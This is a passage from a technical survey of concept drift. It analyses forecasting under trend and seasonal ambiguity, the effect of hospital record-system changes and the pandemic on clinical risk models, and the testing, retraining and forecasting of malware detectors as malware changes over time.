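|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, observed | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Second year if it is a trend | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Second year if it is a season | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Latest correction kept | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Many mixtures of trend and seasonal pattern also fit the record. If the trend adds $b$ minutes per quarter, a suitable seasonal pattern can account for the rest, whatever the value of $b$. The forecast for each quarter of the second year is then the value from the same quarter of the first year plus $4b$. The same ambiguity arises when a network receives both a trend and a yearly wave, as in the method of Cai and Ye, and its training data cover a single year. Its forecast may depend on incidental details of training.

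If the company considers the two explanations equally likely, forecasting from either one gives an expected squared error of 32, because the forecast is either perfect or off by eight minutes all year. Keeping the latest correction, as the last-period model does, gives 22, and the midpoint between the two forecasts gives 16. The last-period model is therefore a reasonable choice for a company that can't tell a trend from a cycle, even though its forecast is almost certainly wrong.

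A longer record can settle the matter. If each quarterly estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one minute, the first quarter of the second year is enough, since the change from a year earlier should be either eight minutes or zero, give or take 1.4. A small trend combined with large seasonal changes takes longer to detect. With two complete years, the estimated yearly trend has a standard error of 0.7 minutes, so a trend of one minute a year could easily be missed, or seem to appear when there is none. A third year halves that error, provided the seasonal pattern stays the same.

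The appliance data on which *CODA* did well cover about four and a half months, including half a month for testing. If energy use in that house follows the seasons, a learner could have reduced its error by assuming that the change from one season to the next would continue. But if it had kept that assumption for another half year, it would have predicted change in the wrong direction.

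## Hospital records: abrupt changes that no trend foretells

A longer record can separate a trend from a seasonal pattern, but it doesn't help predict a change that somebody decides to make. For example, hospitals replace their software, and insurers stop paying for procedures. Such decisions can change the data from one day to the next, and so can an epidemic.

### One hospital changes its software

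In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced CareVue, the record system in its intensive-care units, with a system called MetaVision. Heart rate changed from item 211 in the database to item 220045, and the other measurements got new numbers too. A model that relied on the old numbers suddenly received empty columns.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much these changes hurt predictions on MIMIC-III, a public database of this hospital's intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012. The public version hides the true dates, so they obtained special access to the year of each admission. Their models use data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die there. For each year, they retrained each model on data from all earlier years and tested it on that year's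 patients.

They compared several versions of the inputs. The raw version has 181 measurements, each identified by its item number. In the grouped version, experts merged items that measure the same thing, such as the two heart-rate items, into 68 clinical categories. The table shows AUC, the ranking measure also used for the loan defaults, where guessing scores 0.5. The drop is the difference between the AUC in the first test year, 2003, and the AUC in the worst later year. LSTM and GRU-D are recurrent networks.

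| Model | Average AUC, raw | Average AUC, grouped | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Yearly retraining on raw inputs didn't help much. Most models recovered slowly, and GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of new data. Extrapolating the weights would not have helped either, because the weight for item 220045 had no past values from before the switch.

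Grouping prevented most of the drop in scores, though the LSTM still lost 0.13. Automatic alternatives did worse. Compressing the raw inputs into fewer dimensions gave consistently lower scores than using the raw inputs directly, and grouping items by matching their descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped only some of the models. Part of the higher average with grouped inputs is unrelated to the switch. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years, logistic regression still scored 0.85 with grouped inputs and 0.71 with raw ones. The smaller drops are therefore better evidence of robustness than the higher averages.

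The experts knew both record systems when they wrote the groups. A developer could have prepared the same groups in time without using future data, because a hospital has to set up the new item numbers before anyone can use them.

### How common such shifts are

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, looked for shifts in the records of over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes over the next three months, including new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and procedures. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year and one on the current year, then tested both on the current year. They counted a shift if the newer model was significantly better and its AUC was more than 0.01 higher. Like the transfer ratio of Iovine and colleagues, this comparison distinguishes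 a model that has become outdated from data that have become harder to predict.

They found shifts in 98 of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year (9.7%), and 62 of those shifts were in 2020. A year has at most 242 combinations, so at least a quarter of the outcomes shifted in 2020, compared with fewer than 5% in an average earlier year.

Ji and colleagues also searched for subgroups of patients with a shift and found one in 93.0% of the combinations. They looked for patients on whom the older model does worse, and their method can use the outcome itself to define the subgroup, so an operator could not always have identified these patients beforehand.

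Of the 36 shifts before 2020, 32 concerned laboratory results, and some of these came from changes in record-keeping. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories changed the formula they used to estimate kidney function. A model trained to predict a low value under the old formula could be right about the patient's kidney function and still be marked wrong because the laboratory had recorded the result under the new formula. Ji and colleagues merged the six versions of this outcome into one. Its frequency then stayed between 2.5% and 3.1%, and the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 data.

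Other shifts had no such remedy. In 2019, the share of heart-failure patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, which Ji and colleagues attribute to a change in what Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would pay for. The relation between patients' condition and whether they received a consultation had changed, although the patients themselves were no different.

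The pandemic changed the inputs as well. Claims for diabetes fell in 2020 while prescriptions of metformin, a diabetes drug, rose, presumably because patients still had the disease but skipped routine visits. Ji and colleagues tried building a model on the less affected inputs, but this didn't correct the shift. Grouping works when the same quantity is recorded under a new name, but it can't fill in records that are missing because patients skipped visits.

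### Methods that look for what stays the same

Some training methods try to find stable features without an expert. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested five of them in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, using MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital. All the intensive-care records came from MetaVision, so the record system did not change. The researchers grouped admissions into 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019, and predicted four outcomes four hours after admission.

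They first measured how much worse a model trained on 2008–2010 data performed in later years. The drop was largest for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with an AUC loss of 0.090 by 2017–2019. Predictions of stays longer than three days also got clearly worse, while predictions of death and of mechanical ventilation declined less. For 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the old model would miss five cases and raise 32 false alarms, compared with the four missed cases and 25 false alarms doctors would have expected from its 2008–2010 results.

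Training on all data from 2008–2016 raised the AUC by up to 0.049 compared with the old model. The AUC was still up to 0.071 below that of a model trained on 2017–2019, leaving room for improvement. One of the five methods looks for features that work with the same final classifier in every period. Three make the features or predictions from different periods statistically similar, and the last gives more weight to the period with the largest errors. In some runs, the three matching methods also used unlabelled data from up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019. None of the five was meaningfully better than ordinary training on 2008–2016, and some were slightly worse.

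One possible reason is that outcome rates changed. The share of patients with long stays rose from 29.8% in 2008–2010 to 35.2% in 2017–2019. Features that separate long stays from short ones should therefore have different distributions in the two periods, and a method that makes the distributions match may discard useful information.

These methods don't extrapolate, so their failure isn't evidence for or against forecasting. We also can't tell from the three-year groups whether performance declined steadily or in a few abrupt drops.

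### What an extrapolator does at a break

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 with a fixed model trained on 2016 data. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, but rapid drift after that. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died was 18.3% for the 2016 scores, 15.7% for 2019 and 14.3% for 2020.

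The overall rate of hospitalization or death was 3.76%, 3.88% and 3.89% after the first three Decembers, then 3.13% and 2.97% after the next two. Kolla and colleagues link the fall to the pandemic. But most of the 90 days after December 2019 came before the first US lockdowns, so something else may have contributed. The table shows four simple forecasts of these rates, in percent.

| Forecast | After December 2019 (actual 3.13) | After December 2020 (actual 2.97) |
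|---|---|---|
| Average of all past years | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| Latest rate | 3.89 | 3.13 |
| Latest rate plus the last change | 3.90 | 2.37 |
| Straight line through all past years | 3.97 | 3.20 |

None of the forecasts predicts the break. The two that extrapolate do slightly worse than the one that reuses the latest rate, because the rate had been rising. A year later, repeating the last change has an error of 0.60 points, compared with 0.16 for reusing the latest rate. Noise can't explain errors this large, since with five million patients the rates have a standard error below 0.01 points.

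An extrapolator can thus go wrong twice, first by carrying the old slope past the date when it stopped applying. Suppose a quantity has changed by $d$ per period, then jumps by $J$ and stays flat. At a horizon of $h$ periods, a forecast that repeats the last value before the jump is off by $J$, and one that extends the slope is off by $J - hd$. If the jump is equally likely to go up or down, the expected squared errors are $J^2$ and $J^2 + h^2d^2$. If the old slope resumes after the jump, these expected squared errors swap. So whether extrapolation does harm at the break depends on whether the slope continues after it, whatever the size of the jump.

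The second error comes from treating the jump as a slope. Suppose the quantity was flat before and after a single jump, and the learner measures it exactly. A forecast that repeats the latest value is right again once one period after the jump has been observed. A forecast that repeats the last change predicts a second jump of the same size. A straight line fitted to the last six periods, which reduced noise well in the threshold example, takes longer to recover. Its next six forecasts add 67%, 113%, 140%, 147%, 133% and 100% of the jump to the old value. The overshoot is largest four periods after the jump, when an operator might think the trouble is over.

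Seasonal forecasts have a similar problem. In *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, the seasonal model normally trained on the year before the test period. The researchers could not use it after the pandemic because the training year would have fallen during the pandemic.

### Detecting a break and retraining

Ji and colleagues report that in April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a sepsis alert that had started giving false warnings. To keep a model running, an operator has to retrain it, and newer studies measure how well retraining works.

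In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict, when a patient arrives, whether they will be admitted. Without retraining, the model's AUC averaged 0.875 on visits from 2018 to 2023. Retraining every six months raised it to 0.893. Retraining had a larger effect on planning, cutting the average error in the predicted number of beds from 7.4 a day to 4.0. Retraining every three months was no better than every six.

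Performance was worst in early 2022, during the region's first major wave of COVID-19. Williams and colleagues retrained on all past data, which they note may leave a recent change badly under-represented. By a rough count, the first quarter of 2022 made up only about 4% of the data available when it ended. Training on a shorter window would let the model respond faster but leave it fewer examples. Mazzetto and Upfal's adaptive window is meant to resolve this trade-off.

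Retraining also has to wait for labels. With a 90-day outcome, the first complete labels arrive three months after the break. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for breaks without labels, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its detector compares a model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones. It found a shift in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 wave and lockdown. Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals.

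They report that these updates raised the AUC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. That is hard to believe, because it would mean the unchanged model's AUC was at most 0.56, close to guessing. It is plausible that the updates helped, but the reported size of the gain is not usable. Like other methods that work without labels, the detector can also miss a change that affects only the outcomes, such as the fall in consultations after Medicare changed its payments.

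Removing the inputs that changed most didn't reduce the drift in the veterans' score, though it is simpler than retraining. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model on 2016 data without those inputs, its performance drifted as much as before.

### Breaks with a known date

One objection is that many breaks are no surprise. US hospitals knew that they would have to change from the ninth to the tenth revision of the international disease codes on 1 October 2015. A forecaster could include such a date in the model:

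$$y_t = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 after it. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* used a model of this general kind, which also allows the slope to change, to study how often doctors recorded each group of diagnoses before and after the switch.

That works in hindsight, but before the switch $s_t$ is always 0, so every value of $\gamma$ fits the record equally well. A forecaster who knows the date knows when to stop trusting the old slope, but not how large the jump will be. The forecaster could estimate its size from hospitals that switched earlier, or from a sample of records that staff code in both systems.

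Knowing about a change doesn't show whether it matters, either. Two of the Toronto hospitals introduced a more sensitive test for heart damage in 2015, but Subasri and colleagues detected no shift. At another hospital, shifts did occur when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests.

The most useful advance knowledge is a translation from old records to new ones, as with the heart-rate items. An official translation existed for the 2015 switch, but translating the codes was much harder. *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* reports that the number of procedure codes rose from about 4,000 to 72,000. For diagnoses, *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that 27% of the translations were convoluted and 3% of the codes had no equivalent.

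Lee and colleagues trained a model on insurance records up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Although they applied the official translation between the old and new codes, the model's AUC declined gradually and then fell rapidly between October and December 2015. They then used records from those three months to reweight the patients in the earlier records, so that the mix of codes resembled the new one. For predicting heart failure a year ahead, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.004 to 0.018 for four types of network. The scores were still below 0.60, and guessing would score about 0.5 on the same test.

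## Malware detection: change caused by an opponent

Malware authors change their programs to get past detectors, whereas the Boston hospital did not renumber its measurements to defeat a model. Drift in malware therefore depends partly on the model itself. This could make the drift easier to forecast, because the authors' aim is known, or harder, because they can react to whatever the defender does.

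### Why malware and harmless software both change

Many malware detectors for Android phones examine an app without running it. They list features such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains, and learn which of these are more common in malware. Malware authors lose income when their programs are detected, and an easy change is often enough to remove the features that led to detection. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, which lets them check whether a change avoids detection before release.

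New *families*, groups of malware with similar behavior, also keep appearing. But *SEED* (2026) notes that families and patterns of features persist, evolve and return, so a detector that forgets old malware can miss it when it comes back.

Harmless apps change because developers add functions and new versions of Android offer new ways to do old things. A detector trained on last year's harmless apps may mistake a new function for a sign of malware.

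### Three rules for testing a detector

Published detectors have reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argue that flawed tests inflate such scores, and propose three rules:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app, as in any time-ordered split.
2. Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same stretch of time.
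3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in actual use, which they estimate at about 10% for Android.

The second rule matters because researchers often collect malware and harmless apps from different places. If the malware is older, a detector can separate the two groups by age, for example by checking for a system function that didn't exist when the malware was written. The email test in *AURA* has this weakness because its legitimate mail is old.

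Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on two well-known detectors, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin, a linear classifier, uses features like those listed above. MaMaDroid, a random forest, uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another. The table shows their F1 scores with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split into ten parts, each tested in turn | 0.91 | 0.83 |
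| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A random split is especially misleading for malware because it usually puts at least one member of each family into the training data, and that one may be enough for a detector to recognize the rest. In use, a detector has to classify the first members of a new family without having trained on any of them.

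Breaking the third rule can hide the problem altogether. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with a correct time order. A detector that labels every app as malware would score 0.95 on the same test, since it would catch all the malware and be right nine times out of ten. With 10% malware in the test data, the same MaMaDroid model scored only 0.30.

To summarize a detector's performance over several periods, Pendlebury and colleagues use the *area under time*, or AUT. If the detector scores $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_N$ in $N$ successive test periods,

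$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac12 s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac12 s_N}{N-1}.$$

For a detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in three successive months, the AUT is (0.45 + 0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.775. This is slightly more than the plain average of 0.767, because the first and last months count half as much as the middle one.

AUT does not reflect the order of the scores, so a detector that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would also get 0.775. The order can matter to an operator. Over two years of testing, a neural network had a higher AUT than Drebin (0.64 versus 0.58), but Drebin was better for the first few months. An operator who retrains every month or two might therefore prefer Drebin.

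In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from five years and again found that performance can fall by up to 50% once the biases are removed. They also studied Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced.

### What happens to a detector over a decade

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test without much drift. They then tested the detectors on apps from 2016–2017 and from 2018–2025. The results below are for LightGBM, which had the highest F1 on the first two tests.

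| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Nearly all the damage is missed malware. The other three detectors missed 64% to 70% of malware in the last period, also with few false alarms. Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps behave more consistently. The detectors may also have learned to detect signs of old malware. An unfamiliar app lacks those signs whether it is harmful or not, so the detector labels it harmless. Either way, the operator gets little warning, because missed malware sets off no alarm.

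F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered for 2019–2022 and fell again between 2023 and 2024. These changes may partly reflect how F1 is calculated, because it falls when malware is scarcer even if the detector's error rates stay the same. With the error rates in the last row of the table, for example, F1 would be 0.52 if half the apps were malware and 0.27 if only 1% were. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malware and harmless apps but found too little malware in 2017 and from 2023 on.

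How much a detector's performance declines also depends on the dataset. On an older set of Android apps, Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM on data from 2012. Its F1 fell from 0.86 for 2013 to 0.67 for 2014, then leveled off at 0.68 for 2015–2018.

### Generating the malware of the next period

In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues at the antivirus company Avast tried to anticipate changes in malware. They give three reasons why malware may be partly predictable. A family that is spreading quickly will probably keep spreading for a while. Malware authors copy each other's successful techniques. They also have a reason to make small, easy changes to their malware, because many antivirus systems look for simple patterns that such changes can break.

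The method uses *generative adversarial networks*, which are pairs of networks trained against each other. Here, the generator changes the features of an older malware file, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the result from real malware of the following period. As both improve, the generator learns what typically changed between the two periods.

Without a further restriction, the generator could turn every old file into the same convincing new one. The researchers therefore train a second generator, $G_b$, which converts new malware back into old. If $z$ is an old file and $x$ a new one, training penalizes the reconstruction errors

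$$\lVert G_b(G(z)) - z\rVert_1 + \lVert G(G_b(x)) - x\rVert_1.$$

To keep this penalty low, the output of $G$ has to retain enough information to recover the original.

The networks also receive the malware's family, because families change in different ways and at different speeds. The researchers train one generator for each past time step and apply all of them to the malware in the current training data. They run each generator with every family label, so that a change seen in one family can also be tried on another. Finally, they train an ordinary classifier on both the real and the generated files.

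This resembles adding the last observed change to the latest estimate, except that the method changes examples rather than weights and uses every past step. Because three quarters of the malware in each training batch is real, a wrong forecast adds some useless examples but doesn't replace what the classifier learns from recent data.

### How much the generated malware helped

The researchers used two collections of Windows programs. Ember, which is public, contains a million files from 2018 and earlier, grouped by month. The other contains 3.7 million files that Avast received between July and December 2019, grouped by week. They trained the classifier on three months of Ember data or four weeks of Avast data and tested it on the next month or week. They then moved the window forward and repeated the test.

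The baseline is a classifier retrained on each new window without generated files. For an upper bound showing what a perfect forecast could achieve, the researchers added real malware from the test period to the training data, but not the files used for testing.

They also tried *adversarial training*, which alters the features of known malware in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The table shows the average change in malware detection rate from each addition, in percentage points, with the classifier set to flag about 1% of harmless files as malware.

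| Added to the training data | Ember | Avast |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Generated future malware | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 | +7.0 |

The generated malware produced 22% of the possible gain on Ember and 46% on the Avast data. The paper's headline improvement of up to 13% comes from the week starting 30 September 2019, the best of about 22 test weeks. On Ember, the largest gain was 3.7 points. Detection was slightly lower than the baseline in two of the Avast weeks, and in the last week the classifier raised three times as many false alarms.

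Adversarial training made the classifier better at recognizing the kind of altered malware it had trained on, but hardly helped it recognize the malware that appeared later. Malware writers can change a file in many ways, and they evidently don't tend to make the changes that would hurt the classifier most. Bošanský and colleagues cite earlier successes with similar training against spam, where one classifier's score fell by up to 7% over time instead of 17%. They made their own comparison stricter by using a regularly retrained classifier as the baseline.

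Their second experiment, which produced the figures above, was easier than real use in other ways. To save computation, the researchers used only 100 of the 2,381 features. They also kept only the 21 malware families in each collection whose features differed most between training and test data. This makes sense for testing whether the method can work at all, since a forecast can't help with a family that doesn't change. But an operator couldn't choose families this way, because it requires data from the test period.

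With all features and families, a classifier retrained weekly on the Avast data detected over 95% of malware at a false-alarm target of 0.1%, and even real malware from the test week improved detection only slightly. The gain from forecasting is therefore probably smaller than 3.2 points for a complete detector, at least with weekly retraining. On Ember, with monthly retraining, real future malware added about 5 to 12 points, so a forecast could help more when updates are less frequent.

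It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from forecasting, because generated examples can help just by adding variety. Bošanský and colleagues mention a study in which generated members of rare malware families raised accuracy by 7%, with no attempt to forecast future malware. Testing a generator trained on pairs of periods in shuffled order would show how much chronological order contributes to the gain, but the comparison doesn't include one.

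### Families that have not appeared yet

The method needs existing malware to start from. Its family label has 21 possible values, with none for a new family, and the researchers could measure change only in families with both older and newer samples. Their results therefore do not directly show how well the method would detect a family on its first day. A forecast might still help if the new family borrows a technique from an old one, because the method tries each family's changes on the others. If the new family uses a technique that no earlier malware used, the generators have no examples to learn it from, just as the hospital's new item numbers had no history.

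This may not matter much for next week's malware, most of which probably belongs to families already in circulation, but it matters a great deal over years. In Haque and colleagues' Android collection, only ten families appear in every year up to 2024. More than 150,000 malware samples, about 40% of the total, have no family label, so a method that learns how each family changes could not use them without modification.

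### Retraining, and what the labels cost

On the Avast data, retraining made a far larger difference than forecasting. Classifiers trained in July and early August detected only 60–75% of malware in October, while those trained in September detected over 95%. The test used all families and features, so we can't compare this gain directly with the 3.2-point gain from generated malware. The older classifiers improved again to above 80% in late November, so their decline was no steadier than the decline on the Android data.

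The main obstacle to retraining is labeling. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains that labeling a program requires an expert to take it apart, or someone to run it in an isolated environment and watch what it does, and that neither approach scales. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review 80.

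The usual solution is *active learning*, in which experts label only the apps expected to improve the detector most, often those it classifies with the least confidence. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much this helped Drebin over two years of monthly updates. The last column is based on a rate of 80 labels a day.

| Share of new apps labeled | Labels | AUT | Days of labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
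| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 9 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 45 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 225 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 900 |

The first 709 labels provide just over half of the gain from labeling everything. Labeling everything would take longer than the two years the test covers and is no better than labeling a quarter of the data.

Labels also take time to become reliable. Antivirus programs sometimes label a file harmless and change the label later, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that labels settle after about a year. Researchers who use old data already have the settled labels, but an operator would have to retrain on provisional ones or wait. In their forecasting test, Bošanský and colleagues used training data right up to the test week, which assumes that labels arrive immediately. A delay would leave more drift to anticipate, but their generators would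 also have to forecast further ahead, and they didn't test whether the generators work more than one period ahead.

McFadden and colleagues train a single network to call an app harmless, call it malware, or pass it to an expert, whose labels it can then learn from. When the network had no experts or new labels, its AUT was on average 5.2 points higher (on a scale of 100) than that of the best competing detector, but the four results ranged from 3.7 points lower to 10.5 points higher. Part of the gain may come from favoring recent data, since rewards in training count eleven times as much for an app from the twelfth month as for one from the first.

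Another way to save effort is to retrain only after detecting a change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this with retraining on every batch of 50 samples and with never retraining. The drift detectors need no labels because they detect changes only in the features. Retraining after detected drift was about as accurate as retraining on every batch and required far fewer new models.

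However, their models distinguish one malware family from another, not malware from harmless apps. They also chose each model's settings using the test samples, and acknowledge that this makes the accuracies an upper bound. The results support the idea that many retraining runs are unnecessary, but don't show how well such a system would protect a phone.

Filters that detect misuse of language models also benefit from updates. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a filter trained on one month of data caught 98.0% of attempts, and weekly retraining raised this to 99.8%.

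### Would a forecast change what malware authors do?

There is evidence that malware writers react to detectors. They test their programs against detection tools, and spammers similarly changed their messages as filters improved. But the experiments by Bošanský and colleagues can't show how malware writers would react to a forecast. The people who wrote the 2018 and 2019 malware had never encountered a detector trained on the generated files, so they had no reason to avoid what it predicted. De Silva and colleagues' simulation can't show this either, because its predictions had no effect on the data.

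The rest of this section is an argument that uses invented numbers. Suppose a malware author can disguise a program in two ways. Change A costs 1 and change B costs 3. The author earns 10 if the program gets past the detector and nothing if it doesn't. The defender can prepare for only one of the changes.

| Defender prepares for | What the author knows | Author's choice | Author's average profit |
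|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | That the defender isn't prepared | A | 9 |
| A | Nothing of the preparation | A | −1 |
| A | That the defender is prepared for A | B | 7 |
| A with probability 60%, B with 40% | Only the probabilities | Either | 3 |
| A with probability 60%, B with 40% | The actual preparation, by testing | The other change | 7.8 |

A forecast is most valuable if the malware author doesn't know about it. Once the author knows that the defender expects change A, the forecast no longer helps catch the program, but it still forces the author to use change B, which costs more. If B cost more than 10, the author would give up.

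Publishing the method is less harmful if the defender chooses at random which change to prepare for. The malware author then knows the odds but not the choice, and earns 3 with either change. But if the author can test the program on the actual detector, choosing at random is worse for the defender than always preparing for A, since the author earns 7.8 instead of 7. So in this example, the author's access to the detector can matter more than whether the forecasting method is public.

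The example also suggests that a useful forecast can look wrong in later data. If preparing for A drives malware authors to B, the malware collected afterward will contain little of A, even though A would have been common without the preparation. An antivirus company could look for this effect by making several forecasts, using only some in its products and keeping the rest secret. If the changes it had prepared for then became rarer than the equally likely ones it had kept secret, authors were probably responding to the detector.
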